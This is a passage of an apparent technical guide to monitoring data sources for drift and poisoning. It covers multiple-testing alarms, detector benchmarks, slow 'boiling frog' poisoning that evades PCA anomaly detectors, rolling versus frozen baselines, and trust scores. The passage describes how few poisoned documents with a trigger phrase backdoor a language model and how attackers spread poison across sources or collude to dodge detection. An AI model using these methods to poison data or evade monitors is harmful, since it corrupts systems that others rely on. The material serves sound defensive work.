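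The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of all alarms to a chosen level, q. The company sorts the day's 1,000 p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed) from smallest to largest. It then finds the last one no larger than its rank × q/1,000, and raises an alarm for that test and every one before it. With q = 0.1, the procedure flags ten sources that fail together if each has a p-value of at most 0.001, whereas Bonferroni at the same overall level would require 0.0001. The procedure therefore helps most when several sources fail at once, perhaps because they share a supplier.

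This guarantee covers the tests on one day, but the company monitors for months and acts when it gets an alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that no method that eventually raises a false alarm can limit the share of alarms that are false at every possible stopping point. If nothing has changed and the company stops at the first alarm, every alarm it has is false, even if it waited 10,000 days.

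They propose dividing the error by the expected length of monitoring instead. Suppose the company expects to monitor for 100 days and accepts a false share of 10%. It sets the limit at 0.1/100, or 0.001 per day. If no source changes, the first alarm then takes at least 1,000 days on average. Their method keeps a running score for each data stream and lowers the threshold when several scores rise together. With 1,000 streams, one stream alone would need a score of a million, while ten that changed together would need only 100,000 each. The streams don't have to be independent, provided each score remains valid given the data from all of them.

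Stricter control of false alarms delays detection. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that some methods for limiting the share of alarms that are false raise their thresholds as monitoring continues, so they can be very slow to detect a late change. It also notes that controlling each stream separately roughly fixes the average number of false alarms across all streams. For a company with two engineers on duty, that number may be the most useful to control, because it determines how many alarms they have to investigate.

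Requiring confirmation takes even less effort. If the company acts only when the same batch test fails on two days in a row, 50 false alarms a day become about 2.5, provided the days are independent. This delays the response to a real shift by a day, so it doesn't suit a feed whose first bad file can do all the damage.

### Why each source needs its own charts

Suppose the company also trains a model to recognise messages that report power cuts. It receives 10,000 labelled messages a day from many sources, and 10% are labelled positive, meaning they report a power cut. One source supplies 200 of the 10,000 messages. Overnight, the share of its messages labelled positive jumps from 10% to 40%, while the share for every other source stays the same.

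That source used to send 20 positive labels a day and now sends 80. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,060, or from 10% to 10.6%. The standard error of a share p among n records is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives:

| | All sources together | The one source |
|---|---|---|
| Records a day | 10,000 | 200 |
| Change in positive labels | 0.6 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| Standard error | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |
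| Change in standard errors | 2 | 14 |
| PSI | 0.0004 | 0.54 |

A change of two standard errors in the total happens by chance on about one day in 20, so nobody would investigate it. The total's population stability index (PSI) is 1/500 of the alarm threshold. The same change is obvious on a chart of the source alone.

If a source supplies a share w of the records and the other sources stay the same, its shift, measured in standard errors, is √w times as large in the total as in the source alone. Here w is 0.02 and √0.02 is about 0.14, so a shift of 14 standard errors in the source is a shift of about 2 in the total. Shifts in smaller sources are even harder to detect. Leest and colleagues describe the same problem in models, whose failures in one group of inputs often don't show up in overall measures.

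An average can also hide a shift within a single source. The smaller operator runs 300 of the weather firm's 2,000 stations. If all 300 start reading one degree too high, the firm's average rises by only 0.15 degrees. The operator's readings need their own chart, even though they arrive in the same file as the rest.

Separate charts increase the number of false alarms, and a very small source gives little data to test. With 20 records a day, the standard error of a 10% share is 6.7 points, so the company may have to combine ten days of records before testing.

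A pipeline that charts each source should also keep a chart of the total, which can detect small changes that affect every source. If 50 sources of equal size all rise by one percentage point, and that is about half a standard error for each source, the total rises by more than three of its own standard errors.

### How detectors compare in recent tests

Most recent comparisons cover detectors that monitor a model's error rate rather than the data itself. These detectors can detect a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, but they need the correct labels soon after each prediction. An electricity company learns actual demand quickly, but a company that predicts loan defaults may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

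In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods on seven real datasets, including electricity prices and gas sensors. They shuffled each dataset to remove existing changes, then introduced one artificial change at a random point. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. For each test dataset, they tuned the methods on the other six.

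Their artificial changes resemble faults in a source. They removed all records with above-median values in one column, rearranged the columns, made one class rarer, or replaced one label with another. The table gives F1 scores for detecting sudden changes. F1 combines the share of changes caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | Columns rearranged | Label replaced | High values removed | One class rarer |
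|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| STEPD | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| ADWIN | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| CUSUM | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Of these six methods, only ABCD(X) examines the input columns, while the others monitor the model's errors. It detected rearranged columns almost perfectly but could not detect replaced labels, because it doesn't use labels. More surprisingly, it also missed the removal of high values. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the affected column would have given a statistic of 0.5, since half of the column's distribution had disappeared. Singh's MMD test failed in a similar way, which suggests that a company should test columns individually even if it also uses a method that examines them all together.

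CUSUM's low scores in the benchmark are consistent with the run-length tables, which describe a shift of known size in the charted quantity. In the benchmark, the model kept learning after each change, so its error rate may have risen only briefly or hardly at all. GMA, another method, detected at least 97% of the changes, but only 5–8% of its alarms were correct. Gradual changes were harder for most methods to detect. Because of the shuffling, the results also don't show how well any method works on data with seasonal patterns.

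Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors at their default settings on 16 real and synthetic datasets. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN caught the largest share of changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms but responded slowly.

They also showed how much the results depend on the model being monitored. On one synthetic dataset, a detector called DDM averaged 238,456 records between false alarms when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, but only 1,408 when it monitored a decision tree. If the company replaces its forecasting model, it should therefore reset the alarm thresholds, even if none of its sources has changed.

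Comparisons at default settings can favour a detector just because it raises more alarms. To avoid this, *What Changed?* (2026) first looked for settings at which each detector raised no false alarms on unchanging data. None of the settings tried achieved this for DDM. Page–Hinkley and ADWIN could be tuned this way, but Page–Hinkley then missed every change in SEA, a common synthetic test stream, and ADWIN missed 60% of them. Zero false alarms is a harsh requirement, and the comparison comes from a paper promoting its own method, but the approach is sound because the number of changes a detector catches means little without its false-alarm rate.

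### Data-validation tools

A company doesn't have to write these checks from scratch. Several established tools cover different parts of the work:

| Tool | What it checks |
|---|---|
| TensorFlow Data Validation | Learns a schema from an approved dataset and reports missing columns, wrong types and unexpected values; can also compare distributions between batches |
| Great Expectations | Rules that people write, such as a permitted range, a maximum share of missing values or a minimum number of rows |
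| Deequ | Similar rules for very large tables; can store past measurements and look for unusual new ones, with an option for seasonal patterns |
| Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor | Compares a deployed model's live inputs with statistics and limits computed from a baseline dataset |
| Evidently | Compares distributions column by column; by default uses significance tests for small samples and measures of distance for large ones |

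The first three are most useful for clearly defined faults, such as a missing column or an impossible temperature. Evidently's switch to distance measures avoids alarms over tiny differences in large samples. AWS recommends Model Monitor for early warning of poisoning and lists failing to watch for unexpected shifts in data as a common mistake.

Good evidence on how well such tools work in practice is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 39 of them tool websites. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

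These tools generally check whatever table they receive. If the company runs them on its combined training data, they will miss the source that jumped from 10% to 40% positive labels, so the company has to split the data by source first or configure the tools to do so.

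## Telling an attack from ordinary change

When an alarm goes off because a feed has changed, the electricity company's engineers have to find out why. If the weather firm has switched units, they need to convert the data. If the cause is a heatwave, they don't need to fix anything, but if it is an intruder at the firm, they need to cut off the feed.

As a rule of thumb, NSA and its partner agencies suggest that a slow, gradual change is more likely to be drift, while one that is "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" is more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. They reason that attackers often want a large effect quickly. They give no measurements to support the rule, and it has important exceptions, since attacks can be gradual and ordinary changes can be abrupt.

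### Sudden changes with innocent causes

The same guidance lists three possible causes of drift. The first is a supplier switching from miles to kilometres, which would raise every distance in the feed by 61% overnight and look like an attack under the agencies' own rule. The other two, a new type of malware and a company merger, can also change the data within a day.

The rule is easier to defend if "more likely" means more likely than for a gradual change, and not more likely than an innocent explanation. Suppose the weather feed suffers 0.05 compromises a year, as in the earlier review schedule, and four-fifths of them are sudden. Suppose it also has two sudden innocent changes a year, such as new sensors or new export software, and one gradual innocent change. These are invented figures, but they show how the rule works:

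| | Hostile, per year | Innocent, per year | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change | 0.04 | 2 | 2% |
| Gradual change | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |

A sudden change is twice as likely as a gradual one to be an attack, but 98% of sudden changes are harmless. Suspicious changes are also rare among web images. Carlini and colleagues found none among the changed images in CC-3M except a domain squatter's advertisements.

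Engineers can often recognise a change of units by plotting the station's readings against a neighbour's and fitting a straight line. While both stations report Celsius, the line has a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0. If the station switches to Fahrenheit, the slope becomes about 1.8 and the intercept about 32. An attacker has little reason to imitate this pattern, because the engineers can reverse it with one line of code.

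However, an attacker could use a real change as cover. If the weather firm announces that it will replace its sensors in May, the engineers will expect odd readings that month and may dismiss an alarm they would normally investigate. They should convert or correct the new readings, then test any difference that remains.

### Slow poisoning

An attacker who knows that the company watches for jumps can make changes gradually instead. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) called this a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale of a frog that stays in a pot because the water warms slowly.

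The target was a detector that monitored traffic on an internet backbone using principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the main patterns in which many measurements vary together. The detector learned the four main patterns of normal traffic and flagged any moment when traffic departed too far from them. Because normal traffic changes, it relearned the patterns each week from the previous week's data, leaving out anything it had flagged.

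The attacker wanted to send a flood of traffic through the network without setting off the detector. To prepare, he added junk traffic along the route he planned to use, so that large swings there became part of the normal pattern. Before any poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. The researchers tried two approaches:

- **All in one week.** The attacker watched only his own link and added most junk when it was already busy. When this raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of floods. Raising the miss rate to 50% took about 18% more traffic.
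- **Over several weeks.** The attacker increased average traffic by a fixed percentage each week. At 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

The detector discarded data it flagged, but this gave little protection. On the slower schedules, including 5% a week, it discarded only about 5% of the junk traffic. On the 15% schedule it discarded much more at first, but after about a month it had learned enough from the junk it kept that its rejection rate fell to the same level.

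An earlier summary of the work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), also reported the 50% figure. The summary added that tracking more than four patterns did not protect the detector.

The researchers tested the slow attacks on simulated traffic with no natural change from week to week. They had six months of real data from Abilene, an American research network, but it changed so much that even the unpoisoned detector did not work consistently. They considered simulated traffic a conservative choice, since the detector should do best when traffic is stable. As a result, nobody measured how the slow attack would fare among real changes, which might hide it or disrupt it.

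As a defence, Rubinstein and colleagues replaced variance, which a few extreme values can inflate, with a measure of spread based on medians. They reported that this greatly reduced the attacker's success and made little difference to accuracy when there was no attack. Medians work well when most of the data is unaltered. If an intruder alters 300 of the weather firm's 2,000 stations, the median across all the stations will barely change. But if he controls the firm's export program, he can alter every reading and shift the median as far as he likes.

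Later research went beyond network traffic. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava (2019) studied attackers who add harmless-looking records to shift what a detector treats as normal until it accepts the real attack. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) examined detectors for industrial control systems that use autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal readings and reproduce unfamiliar ones poorly. These detectors also keep learning from new data, but the paper's title describes them as robust to poisoning. The 2009 miss rates describe one kind of detector and therefore can't be applied to every system that retrains.

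### Rolling and frozen baselines

The attack works because each week's data helps to set the standard for the next. Suppose the company tracks the average difference between a station and its neighbour, which normally varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. It accepts any week within two standard deviations of the baseline, then uses that week's data as the new baseline. An intruder raises the station's readings by a quarter of a degree, or half a standard deviation, every week. Ignoring random variation, the distances are:

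| Week | Distance from last week's baseline | Distance from the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5, alarm |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

The intruder passes every weekly check. After twelve weeks, the station reads three degrees too high, six standard deviations from where it started. Comparing its readings with a baseline frozen when the company approved the source would have raised an alarm in week 5.

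Random variation does little to help the weekly check detect the intruder. With no intruder, about 5% of weeks fall outside two standard deviations by chance. With the intruder and a baseline that follows him exactly, about 7% do. Over twelve weeks, this raises the average number of alarms from 0.5 to 0.9, a difference nobody would notice.

A rolling baseline limits how fast a source can change, but not how far it can move over time. A frozen baseline limits the total change to two standard deviations, however slowly an attacker proceeds.

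The company could also use the average of all the data it has accepted as its baseline. Suppose it starts with a year of clean weekly figures, and the intruder always sends the highest value that will pass. Each new week is a smaller part of the average than the last, so the baseline moves more and more slowly. The intruder needs more than six years to reach six standard deviations, compared with three weeks if each week's figure replaced the baseline.

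### The cost of a frozen baseline

Frozen baselines keep raising false alarms after a genuine change in conditions. If a new car park beside the station warms it by one standard deviation, about 16% of weeks will set off an alarm instead of 5%. If the warming is two standard deviations, half will. Engineers who know about the car park will start to ignore the alarms, including any that an intruder causes.

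The outdated baseline also lets an attacker shift readings further in one direction. Because honest readings are now one standard deviation above the baseline, the attacker can lower them by three standard deviations before they fall below the limit.

An average over a very long period has a milder version of the same problem. If a legitimate, permanent change occurs after the company has collected a year of data, the baseline will have moved only halfway to the new level a year later.

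Rubinstein and colleagues note that detectors in changing networks have to retrain periodically and have trouble telling harmless drift from poisoning, so freezing everything isn't realistic. The company can run both comparisons, using the rolling baseline to catch jumps and the frozen one to catch slow movement. The frozen baseline will also stay useful longer if it records the difference between neighbouring stations.

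When the comparison with the frozen baseline raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether to set a new baseline. If the company resets it every quarter to whatever the station is sending, an intruder can move the readings by two standard deviations a quarter, or eight a year, so the boiling frog attack still works, but more slowly. Before setting a new baseline, the company needs evidence from outside the source, such as a reading taken at the station with a calibrated thermometer.

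### Attacks too small to see in the total

Both baselines assume that an attack moves some statistic. A backdoor in a language model may not, because it can require very few documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how few poisoned samples an attack needs. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. As is usual, they trained larger models on proportionally more text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount.

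The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

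To measure success, they added the trigger to 300 test prompts and calculated the rise in the model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly damaged writing. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. The researchers found the same pattern when they further trained existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

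This conflicts with some of the advice in the NSA guidance, which suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples. That may work for false claims, which accurate documents can contradict. But a trigger phrase probably appears nowhere in the clean data, so nothing there contradicts what the model has learned about it. However, Souly and colleagues found that further training on only clean text after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

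The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that developers normally use to turn a raw model into a helpful and safe assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. They also tested only a few simple behaviours, and a more complicated one might need more documents. They tried nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so 250 is not an exact threshold.

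Even so, the result matters for monitoring because 250 documents are almost invisible in a large collection. Suppose a company trains a model on 100 million documents, and all 250 poisoned ones come from a source that supplies 1,000:

| | Whole collection | The one source |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Share poisoned | 0.00025% | 25% |
| Largest possible gap in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.0000025 | 0.25 |
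| Gap needed for significance, against a clean sample of equal size | 0.00019 | 0.06 |
| Chance that ten random documents include a poisoned one | 0.0025% | 94% |

The gap is at least 77 times too small to detect in the whole collection, but somebody who reads ten documents from the one source will probably find a poisoned one. The statistical test would also work on that source if it measured something the poison changes, such as how predictable the text is.

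If a company groups documents by source to look for attacks, an attacker can avoid detection by putting one document in each of 250 sources, perhaps through a comment campaign. The company then has to group documents another way, such as by the account that posted them or an unusual phrase they share. The poisoned documents all contain the same trigger, so a search for rare phrases that recur across unrelated sites might find it, but it would also find many harmless slogans and copyright notices.

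### Finding the cause

The company should first rule out a mistake of its own. It can take last month's stored file, confirm that the file's hash still matches, and run it through today's software. If the output differs from last month's, the company's own code has changed, and the company does not need to contact the weather firm.

The next step is to compare the station with others under different ownership, which shows whether the weather changed or only that station's readings did. It doesn't show whether an intruder or a broken thermometer caused the faulty readings. The comparison also requires a reference that the same fault could not have affected. Gopinath and colleagues list trusted reference data and spare sensors among the measures that can expose a fault already built into a baseline.

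**Asking the source through a second channel.** An intruder who controls the weather firm's server may also control its email, so the engineer should call the phone number recorded when the source was approved. The engineer should ask what changed on 12 May rather than whether the firm switched to Fahrenheit, because a busy employee may agree with any plausible suggestion. A dated work order or release note is better evidence than the employee's memory.

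If the firm knows of no change, that is suspicious but not conclusive, because one of its own suppliers may have made the change without telling anyone. A confirmation can also mislead, since the employee who gives it may be dishonest.

**Checking known-answer records.** The company can test a source on records whose correct answers it already knows. If a contractor labels the messages about power cuts, the company can slip in some that its own staff have labelled and compare the answers. For a weather station, an inspector can put a calibrated thermometer beside the firm's own.

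If someone has altered a share f of the labels at random, the chance that n known-answer records include at least one altered label is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered label, the company needs to check 59 records if 5% of the labels are altered and 299 if 1% are. Honest contractors also make mistakes, so the company should compare the error rate with the contractor's usual rate and not react to a single wrong answer.

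The kind of error is often more informative than the number of errors. If every report of a planned power cut now has the label "maintenance", the contractor has probably changed its definition of that label. If only messages that mention one substation are mislabelled, somebody may be targeting that substation. The known-answer records have to include such messages, or the test will miss the attack. They also have to look like ordinary work and change regularly, because a contractor that recognises them can label them correctly and mislabel the rest.

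Checking who gains from an error can help tell an attack from a fault. A broken thermometer's errors don't depend on electricity prices. If a station reads too high mainly on winter evenings, the company will forecast too little demand and have to buy expensive power at the last minute, which benefits whoever sells it.

Suppose the engineers find 20 separate faults over a winter, and 12 of them fall in the most expensive fifth of hours. If the faults had nothing to do with price, about four would be expected there, and the chance of 12 or more would be about one in 10,000. This calculation assumes the faults are independent and equally likely at any hour. A thermometer that fails in the cold would also produce more faults on winter evenings, so the engineers should check whether equally cold but cheap hours have as many faults.

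Motive alone is weak evidence of an attack, because somebody profits from almost any error. A motive can also mislead when it is unrelated to the model, as with the squatter's advertisements in CC-3M.

### Training with and without the suspect data

The company can measure the damage directly by training two models, one with the suspect data and one without it, and comparing their errors. But removing data can make a model worse simply because it has less to learn from, so the comparison needs a third model as a control. If the company suspects the smaller operator's 300 stations, it could train:

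1. one model on all 2,000 stations
2. one without the suspect 300
3. one without 300 other stations, chosen at random from similar places

If the second model is clearly better than both of the others, the suspect data is probably doing harm. Training is partly random, so the company should train each version several times and check that the difference is larger than the usual variation between runs.

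The test data must come from a different source than the training data. A model trained on readings that are two degrees too high learns to compensate for them, so it may do better than a sound model when the test inputs have the same fault. The company should use temperatures from its own thermometers and actual demand from its meters.

Published examples of this test on real data feeds are hard to find. The closest is the hydraulic simulation that Gopinath and colleagues describe. After sensor drift had reduced recall, removing the influence of the faulty contributions from the model restored much of the lost recall. The cause was an ageing sensor rather than an attacker, which illustrates that the test can show that data is harmful but not that anyone intended the harm.

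It also can't show that a source is safe, because ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor. To look for a backdoor, the company could collect phrases that recur in the suspect documents but are rare elsewhere, add each one to ordinary prompts, and see whether the models respond differently.

A small model may be enough for this search. Souly and colleagues found that the same number of documents poisoned their smallest and largest models, which suggests that a small model trained on the suspect source could reveal a backdoor that would also affect a large one. They did not test this use, and it would fail for any behaviour that only large models can learn.

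### Combining the results

Several weak pieces of evidence can together outweigh the speed of a change. In the earlier example, the odds that a sudden change was hostile were 0.04 to 2, or 1 to 50. Suppose the weather firm can't explain the change, which happens in 80% of attacks but only 10% of innocent cases. That multiplies the odds by 8, giving 8 to 50. If the errors also favour a particular seller, which might be true of 50% of attacks and 5% of innocent cases, the odds are multiplied by another 10, giving 80 to 50. The probability of an attack has then risen from about 2% to about 62%.

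This method assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent, and the company will have to guess most of the percentages. It is still useful for showing which test would change the decision most.

Slow poisoning and an ageing sensor are the hardest pair to tell apart. Both make one station's readings drift gradually away from those of its neighbours, and the firm may be unable to explain either. Replacing the thermometer is a good test, because the error should disappear if the sensor was at fault. If the error continues, someone needs to examine the software and accounts between the station and the company.

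The table gives the usual result of each test for the main causes. Real cases won't always match a row exactly, and they can have more than one cause.

| Cause | Speed | Independent sources | Known-answer records | Source's explanation by phone | Errors favour someone | Model trained without the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real change in the world | Either | Show the same change | Correct | Nothing changed at the source | No | Usually worse |
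| Fault in the company's own code | Usually sudden | Disagree, unless they pass through the same code | Correct at the source, wrong after processing | Nothing changed at the source | No | Often better, until the company fixes the code |
| New units or definitions | Sudden | Disagree by a fixed rule | Wrong by the same rule | Confirms the change and its date | No | Better, until the company converts the data |
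| Ageing sensor | Gradual | Disagree more each month | Increasingly wrong | Often unaware | Only by chance | Better once the error is large |
| Crude attack | Sudden | Disagree | Wrong, sometimes only for certain records | Cannot explain it | Often | Usually better |
| Slow poisoning | Gradual | Disagree more each month | Increasingly wrong, unless the attacker recognises them | Cannot explain it | Often | Better once the error is large |
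| Backdoor from a few documents | Often no visible change in the total | Often nothing to compare | Correct unless they contain the trigger | Often unaware | Hard to tell | No different on ordinary tests |

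## Updating a source's trust score

By the end of a winter, the electricity company has a long history of matching signatures, alarms with innocent causes, and wrong known-answer records for each of its 200 sources. Nobody can reread all these histories every morning before deciding what to do with the new files. A *trust score* condenses each history into one number that shows how much the company currently relies on the source. Engineers update it after every check.

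The company can admit data only from sources whose trust score is above a threshold. It can also give data from higher-scoring sources more weight in training or in search results. When it sets review intervals, it can use the score to estimate how often each source fails and review low-scoring sources sooner.

### The beta model

Suppose the company audits one weather file a day by comparing it with stations under different ownership, and records the delivery as good or bad. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, showed how to turn such a record into a score. They had buyers and sellers on auction sites in mind, but the formula works for deliveries too. With r good audited deliveries and s bad ones,

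score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

The model assumes that each delivery is good with some unknown probability, and that every value of this probability is equally likely before the first audit. After r good and s bad results, the probability follows a beta distribution. The score is the mean of that distribution, which estimates the chance that the next delivery will be good. A new source starts at 0.5, and a source with seven good deliveries and one bad one scores 0.8.

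The score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A source with one good delivery out of two scores 0.5, as does a source with 100 out of 200, but the standard deviation is 0.22 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The source register should therefore hold r and s as well as the score.

A long good record also makes the score slow to change. After 200 good deliveries and then five bad ones, the score is still 201/207, or about 0.97. An intruder could have taken over the weather firm five audits ago and the score would hardly have moved. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) trace this to the assumption that a participant's probability of success never changes, which is false for a source that goes bad.

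Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor f between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the company multiplies both r and s by f. With f = 0.9, a long run of good deliveries brings r close to 10 (the sum of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). Five bad deliveries then reduce r to 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9 and raise s to 4.1, so the score falls to 6.9/12, or about 0.58.

| Forgetting factor | Score after 200 good deliveries | After one bad delivery | After five bad deliveries | Bad deliveries in a row to fall below 0.5 |
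|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forgets nothing) | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 201 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 63 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 2 |

Jøsang and Ismail suggest setting the factor based on how quickly the source may change. With a low factor, the score reacts quickly, but a single mistaken audit can distort it badly. The factor f also limits every score to at most (2 − f)/(3 − 2f). With f = 0.9 the limit is 0.92, so a company that required 0.95 would never admit any source.

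It is probably easier to choose a half-life, the time after which old evidence should count half as much, and calculate the factor f from it. With one audit a day and a half-life of 30 days, f = 0.5^(1/30), or about 0.977. Applying a factor of 0.9 to every hourly file would halve the weight of old evidence in less than seven hours.

If the company forgets old evidence only when a new delivery arrives, a source that sends nothing for six months keeps its old score. If it forgets by calendar time instead, r and s both shrink and the score drifts back toward 0.5. That is reasonable for a source with a good record, but a source with a bad record would also rise toward 0.5 just by sending nothing. The company should therefore let inactivity lower a score but never raise it.

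### Why bad results often count for more

A failed audit usually carries more information than a passed one. Suppose an audit catches half of all bad deliveries and wrongly fails 1% of sound ones. A failure is 50 times as likely with a bad delivery as with a sound one, while a pass is about twice as likely with a sound delivery as with a bad one. The logarithm of the first ratio is nearly six times that of the second, so one failure offsets nearly six passes.

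Accepting a poisoned file into the training set is also worse than refusing a good one, because it may distort every forecast until the next retraining, while a refusal makes one hour's forecast a little worse.

If the company counts each bad delivery five times and keeps f = 0.9, five bad deliveries bring the score down to 0.24 instead of 0.58. One bad delivery takes it from 0.92 to 0.63, and the source then needs 17 good audits to get back above 0.85. This penalty is harsh if the audit was wrong, so the company should apply the extra weight only after someone has confirmed the fault. The weighted score also no longer estimates the chance that the next delivery is good, so the company has to choose its thresholds again.

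In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) describe a search system for medical documents that lowers a source type's weight by five units when it supplies a false document and raises it by three when it supplies a relevant one. They chose these numbers by hand. In their simulation of ten searches, the weights of the two source types that contained the false documents never changed, so the simulation did not test the penalty.

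Results can also be given more weight when more money is at stake. Jøsang and Ismail weight each rating by the value of the sale, so that nobody can build a strong reputation on trivial sales. The electricity company could likewise give more weight to an audit of a winter evening, when errors are expensive, than to one of a mild summer night.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

An audit needs something to compare the data with. For the concert and football listings, the company may have nothing except other listings websites, and no way of knowing which of them to believe. *Truth discovery* methods estimate the reliability of the sources and the truth of their claims together:

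1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each fact, accept the value with the most weight behind it.
3. Score each source by how often its values match the accepted ones.
4. Use these scores as the new weights, and repeat until they settle.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, apply this to language models that look up documents before answering. Their system puts the same question to each source separately and takes a weighted vote. With N sources, each source's weight is N times its agreement rate, minus 1, so a source that agrees only one time in N has zero weight. They report that this beat several alternatives on simulated sources of mixed reliability. They also note that a plain majority vote works only if most of the retrieved documents are trustworthy. Their method starts with such a vote, so it probably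 shares some of that weakness.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) tried the idea on a much larger scale in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They collected 2.8 billion claims, such as a person's nationality, that 16 programs had extracted from the web, and estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages. The programs misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong, so the researchers estimated the programs' errors separately to avoid penalizing a website for a claim it had never made.

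"Knowledge-Based Trust" checked ten claims from each of 100 random websites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the other 15 failed because they offered only trivial facts, such as that the films on a Hindi film site were in Hindi, and none failed because its facts were wrong. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank, a measure based on links from other pages, above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. This is good evidence that a high score meant accurate facts on the web of 2014. The check did not cover low-scoring sites, so it doesn't show how many reliable ones the method undervalued.

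#### When sources copy or collude

This depends on sources making their mistakes independently. In the simpler form of the Google model, a source with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A and each of n false values with probability (1 − A)/n. If A is 0.8 and n is 10, each source that gives a value multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.02, or 40. If two websites say a match starts at seven and three say eight, the odds are 40 to 1 in favour of eight. But if the three copied from one another, they should count as one source, and the odds are 40 to 1 in favour of seven.

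Repeating the steps makes this worse. Suppose the three copying sites share the same 20 errors in 100 listings, while the two independent sites make five errors each, all in other listings. The copying sites win every vote, three to two, so they score 100% although only 80% of their listings are right. The independent sites score 75%, although 95% of theirs are right. In the next round, the copying sites have even more weight.

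*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that shared errors are better evidence of copying than shared true values, because independent sources may both be right but rarely make the same mistake. With the figures above, two independent sites would share a wrong value in about 0.4% of listings, so 20 shared errors in 100 listings would be close to proof of copying. Finding shared errors requires knowing the true values, which in turn requires knowing which sources copied. A model called DEPEN, also from 2009, alternates between estimating the true values and estimating which sources copied, and it gives less weight to the votes of suspected copiers. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes it as the first Bayesian method to do so.

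*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that this kind of detection fails when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few errors. An attacker can exploit this with ten websites that copy an accurate listing but all change the same match. The sites share only one error, but they outvote all other sources on the fact the attacker cares about. Chains of copying, and several sites copying from one, make detection even harder. Dong and colleagues left copying out of their model because nobody had made copy detection work for billions of pages.

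An outside reference makes trust scores less circular. In one experiment, setting the starting scores from Freebase, a large database of facts, instead of giving every source the same score, cut the error in judging claims by about half. The experiment also used Freebase to check the results, so the improvement is probably overstated. For the electricity company, a few dozen listings that staff have confirmed by phoning the venue could serve as the reference.

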